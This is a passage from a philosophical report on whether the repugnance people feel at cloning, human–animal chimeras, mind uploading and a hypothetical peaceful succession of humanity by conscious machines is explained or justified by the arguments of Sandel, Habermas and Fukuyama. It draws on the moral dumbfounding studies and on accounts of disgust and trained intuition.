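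Habermas could answer that the chimera upsets our sense of what a human being is, and that equal respect depends on this sense. This answer fits the feeling better, but there is some evidence that people who care a great deal about the boundaries between kinds are not especially good at respecting others equally. *Essentialist theory of 'hybrids'* reports three studies in which people devalued hybrids of different animal kinds, with similar results in Austria, India and Japan. In the third study, people who thought of races as having essences looked down on mixed-race children in the same way. These results don't show that everyone who dislikes chimeras is a racist, but they do make the dislike an odd thing to rely on for protecting human equality.

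Fukuyama worries about drugs that change people's moods because he thinks our emotions are central to human nature. Yet people are rarely revolted to learn that a colleague takes antidepressants, even if they think doctors prescribe too many of them. Cloning revolts a lot of people, but it doesn't change human nature. A clone would have ordinary human genes and the full range of human emotions, and would presumably grow up to be as reasonable as anyone else.

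The table shows which of eight cases have the feature each author objects to. It is this report's own reading, and the column on repugnance is based on common observation rather than surveys.

| Case | Usual repugnance | Sandel: drive to mastery | Habermas: one person designs another | Fukuyama: human nature changed or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive tutoring | Slight | Yes | Only in extreme cases | No |
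| Mood-changing drugs | Slight | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| The embryo case | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Cloning a person | Strong | Yes | Yes | No |
| A human–animal chimera | Strong | Sometimes | Only if it is a person | Yes |
| Uploading, if she survives | Mixed | No | No | No |
| The designed succession | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The undesigned succession | Strong | Weakly | Weakly | Yes |

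Habermas's argument is strongest on enhancement and cloning. It explains less of the repugnance at the designed succession than it seems to, because most people who recoil from the plan aren't feeling sorry for the machines. Fukuyama's argument is strongest on the chimera and the two successions. None of the three arguments explains why people are repelled by uploading even on the assumption that the woman survives, though they may not believe that she does.

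### Are the reasons found afterwards?

All three authors felt uneasy first and then looked for reasons, so the reasons they found may have played no part in causing the unease. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks people usually make moral judgements by intuition and then search for arguments to support them.

The best-known evidence comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). The term means stubbornly keeping a moral judgement, with some puzzlement, without having reasons for it. The researchers interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia. In one story, an adult brother and sister called Mark and Julie have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory cooks and eats a piece of a human body donated for research. The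 experimenter also dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and asked the students to drink the juice, and offered to buy their souls for two dollars, on a form marked as non-binding. For comparison, the students discussed whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

The experimenter argued against whatever the students said. At first 20 per cent accepted what Julie and Mark had done, and by the end 32 per cent did. The rest still objected, although the experimenter had reminded them that there was no risk of pregnancy and that nobody had been harmed. Students said significantly more often that they couldn't explain their view when discussing the incest, the cannibalism and the soul than when discussing Heinz. Haidt told The Believer (2005) that this flustered some students, while others were what his student Scott Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded".

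The study has had more influence than its size justifies. McHugh (2018), in *It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!*, points out that it never appeared in peer-reviewed form and that it lacks a figure for how many of the students were dumbfounded.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had reasons that the interviewer had talked them out of mentioning. They first asked 24 students to rate the story's believability from 0 to 100. The students could believe that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

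The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved of the incest. None of the 21 changed their minds, and 15 appeared dumbfounded, at some point choosing the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. But when the researchers asked what they believed, all 21 said they couldn't accept that the incest would have no bad consequences. Most of those whose answers conflicted explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

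In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students twice, four weeks apart, asking for their moral judgement in one survey and their beliefs about harm in the other. Only 14 students believed both that the incest was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had nevertheless called it wrong. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another gave up her principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53. Expecting damage to the relationship predicted disapproval, and disgust no longer predicted it once the researchers took that expectation into account.

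This shows that many apparently speechless people have something to say, but not that what they say is why they object. McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that a person can agree with a reason offered to them without having based their judgement on it. They also object to how the number of dumbfounded students fell from four to one, since pointing out people's inconsistencies is itself a kind of social pressure. In their own studies, they ruled out dumbfounding only for people who had both volunteered a reason and endorsed it and, in the second study, had also applied it consistently to other cases. They still found dumbfounding. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture slides from 2025–26, adds that Royzman and colleagues left out the Heinz story, so they had nothing to compare the incest story with.

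Dumbfounding seems to happen, but less often than Haidt's interviews suggested. The disbelief that Royzman and colleagues found is a bigger problem for Sandel than the dumbfounding. His thought experiment about safe cloning works only if readers believe the cloning is safe, and a reader who remembers how many attempts it took to produce Dolly may still think cloning is dangerous. If so, the reader's remaining unease is about safety, and Sandel has no hidden reason to uncover.

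The same could be true of AI succession. A reader may accept for the sake of argument that the succession is peaceful and the successors are conscious, and still picture robots shooting people, or a planet full of busy machines that feel nothing. His horror would then be a response to things the two cases were meant to leave out. A psychologist could look into this as the third study did, by asking people in one survey whether they object to the succession and in another, some weeks later, whether they believe it would be peaceful.

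### Things that are both born and made

The Finnish bioethicist Jussi Niemelä, in *What Puts the ‘Yuck’ in the Yuck Factor?* (2011), explains repugnance at biotechnology without assuming it contains any wisdom. In BioEdge's summary, humans evolved a disgust at dangerous food and germs, and they also have a *folk biology*, a set of instinctive assumptions about how living things behave. Cloning seems strange to people because it is mechanical and asexual, which violates these assumptions. According to a passage in Patheos' *Why cloning is yucky* (2010), folk biology leads people to class clones as artefacts because somebody manufactures them.

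This is very close to Habermas's distinction between the grown and the made. Habermas thinks people who no longer make the distinction may lose something their morality needs, while Niemelä thinks they are only confused by a case they didn't evolve to handle.

Repugnance seems to arise when something belongs to two categories that people expect to be separate, like a manufactured baby, a talking pig, or a wife who runs on a server. Being made can't be enough to cause it, since people aren't repelled by kettles. Understood as a claim about mixed categories, Niemelä's explanation fits the cases in the table better than any of the three arguments. It covers cloning, the chimera, uploading and both successions, and it excludes tutors and pills. It doesn't explain why some people would also be upset if humanity died out peacefully and nothing replaced it. That reaction looks more like grief than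 disgust, and attachment to humanity explains it better.

Niemelä's explanation is not an independent objection. If something doesn't fit our mental categories, it doesn't follow that anyone should ban it, and we may need better categories. The explanation also doesn't refute the three arguments, since a person can recoil from cloning for a silly reason when there is also a good one.

### Can an argument correct the feeling?

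Defenders of the three arguments can reply that giving reasons for a feeling may refine it as well as describe it, so we should expect some mismatch between the reasons and the original feeling. In *The Yuck Factor and the Evolution of Moral Disgust* (Darwinian Conservatism, 2009), Arnhart observes that people can reason themselves into and out of disgust. Some people regard marriage between cousins as incest and find it disgusting, but their disgust may go away if they conclude that it carries very little risk for the children.

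Sandel can use this reply. Most people are calm about tutoring, but he hopes that once they understand what troubles them about the designer child, they will become more uneasy about the college consultant. Extending a reaction by argument is legitimate in principle. Many people, for example, first felt sorry for mistreated dogs and only later, after some argument, for pigs.

But if a defender could call every mismatch a refinement, no articulation would ever fail the test of fit. An author who corrects a feeling should at least keep the cases he started from. Habermas would have trouble here, because the argument from authorship gives no reason to mind a chimera that nobody designed, although revulsion at chimeras was among the feelings he set out to make sense of. The correction should also make some difference to people who accept it. A convinced follower of Sandel ought to become calmer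 about the undesigned succession. If he is as horrified as before, he probably had something else in mind from the start. (Feelings can lag behind beliefs, of course, as anyone knows who is afraid of harmless spiders.)

### What training has anyone had?

In *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, McConnell and Kennett (2016) use the philosopher Karen Jones's distinction between tracking reasons and responding to them to decide when repugnance deserves trust. A shark tracks reasons, since its instincts usually lead it to food, but it will go on taking bait because it can't step back and ask whether the food hides a hook. Human beings can question their instincts in this way. Trainee surgeons, for example, feel disgust at blood and organs, which is useful in ordinary life because it protects people from disease. In the operating theatre they learn to discount the disgust, and it fades with practice.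 McConnell and Kennett conclude that intuitions have authority only when people have trained them through reflection and experience and continue to check them through reflection.

They also explain why it isn't enough for a feeling to turn out to be right. Emily is doing a doctorate in chemistry and feels restless and sad. She quits, thinking she is lazy, and later realises that the work never suited her. But she might instead have discovered that she was restless because she had absorbed the idea that women don't belong in science. She would have felt the same on the day she quit, so she couldn't have known from the feeling alone which explanation was true.

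Nobody has had this kind of training with uploads or artificial successors. The surgeon sees whether her patients recover and adjusts, but no one has watched a friend be uploaded and then lived with the result for ten years. People have seen many films about machines that replace us, but screenwriters decide how those turn out. People can also now talk to chatbots every day, which gives them practice with machines that converse but no experience of living beside machines they know to be conscious. Succession would happen only once, and the people who might have learned from it would be gone.

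McConnell and Kennett go too far when they suggest that repugnance at new technologies is merely a response to the unfamiliar. They report that opposition to human cloning fell from about 90 per cent to 80 per cent over some fifteen years, which is a small fall, though people had no human clones to get used to in that time. Training can also carry over from old cases to new ones. We wouldn't need years of experience with a new instrument of torture to trust our horror at it. But it is hard to know which old case a new one resembles. A reader may compare succession to the many occasions on which one people has displaced another, but those were violent and this one isn't. Comparing it to parents making way for their children assumes that the successors are our children in the relevant sense, which the two sides dispute.

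Enthusiasm about uploading is equally untrained, so this isn't an argument for going ahead. McConnell and Kennett allow that repugnance may alert us to a need for caution, as long as it doesn't end the discussion. Some of the intuitions the three authors rely on are also well trained. People have long known overbearing parents and heard from their grown-up children. Sandel can appeal to that experience without mentioning disgust, but the experience mostly supports the mild disapproval people already feel.

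### Explaining the feeling and justifying it

Whether an argument explains the repugnance is a separate question from whether it is sound. Someone may hate the smell of cigarettes without knowing that they cause cancer, but cancer is still a good argument against smoking. Belief in racial purity did explain people's repugnance at mixed marriages, but the argument from racial purity was unsound.

Sandel's argument explains little of the repugnance, because the drive to mastery is present in many things that disgust no one and nearly absent from the undesigned succession. It is still a sound warning about what routine genetic design could do to a society, and even people who have never felt disgust at genetic engineering have a reason to care about that.

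Habermas's distinction between the grown and the made probably explains a good deal of the repugnance, but the fact that something was made is not in itself a reason to object to it. His argument about authorship explains much less, since people recoil from a clone or a chimera whether or not anyone has plans for its life. Yet it gives a strong reason against a narrow class of acts, such as editing a child to be docile, which holds even if the edit is so small and tidy that nobody finds it repulsive.

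Fukuyama's argument from equality is mostly in the second position. He accurately reports what people say they fear, which is losing something essentially human, and this fear fits the chimera and both successions quite well, though not cloning. But he is wrong that equal rights depend on a shared human essence, so the fear doesn't support his conclusion. His separate warning that we may damage our own lives by changing desires we don't understand is sounder, and it applies just as well to a pill that disgusts nobody.
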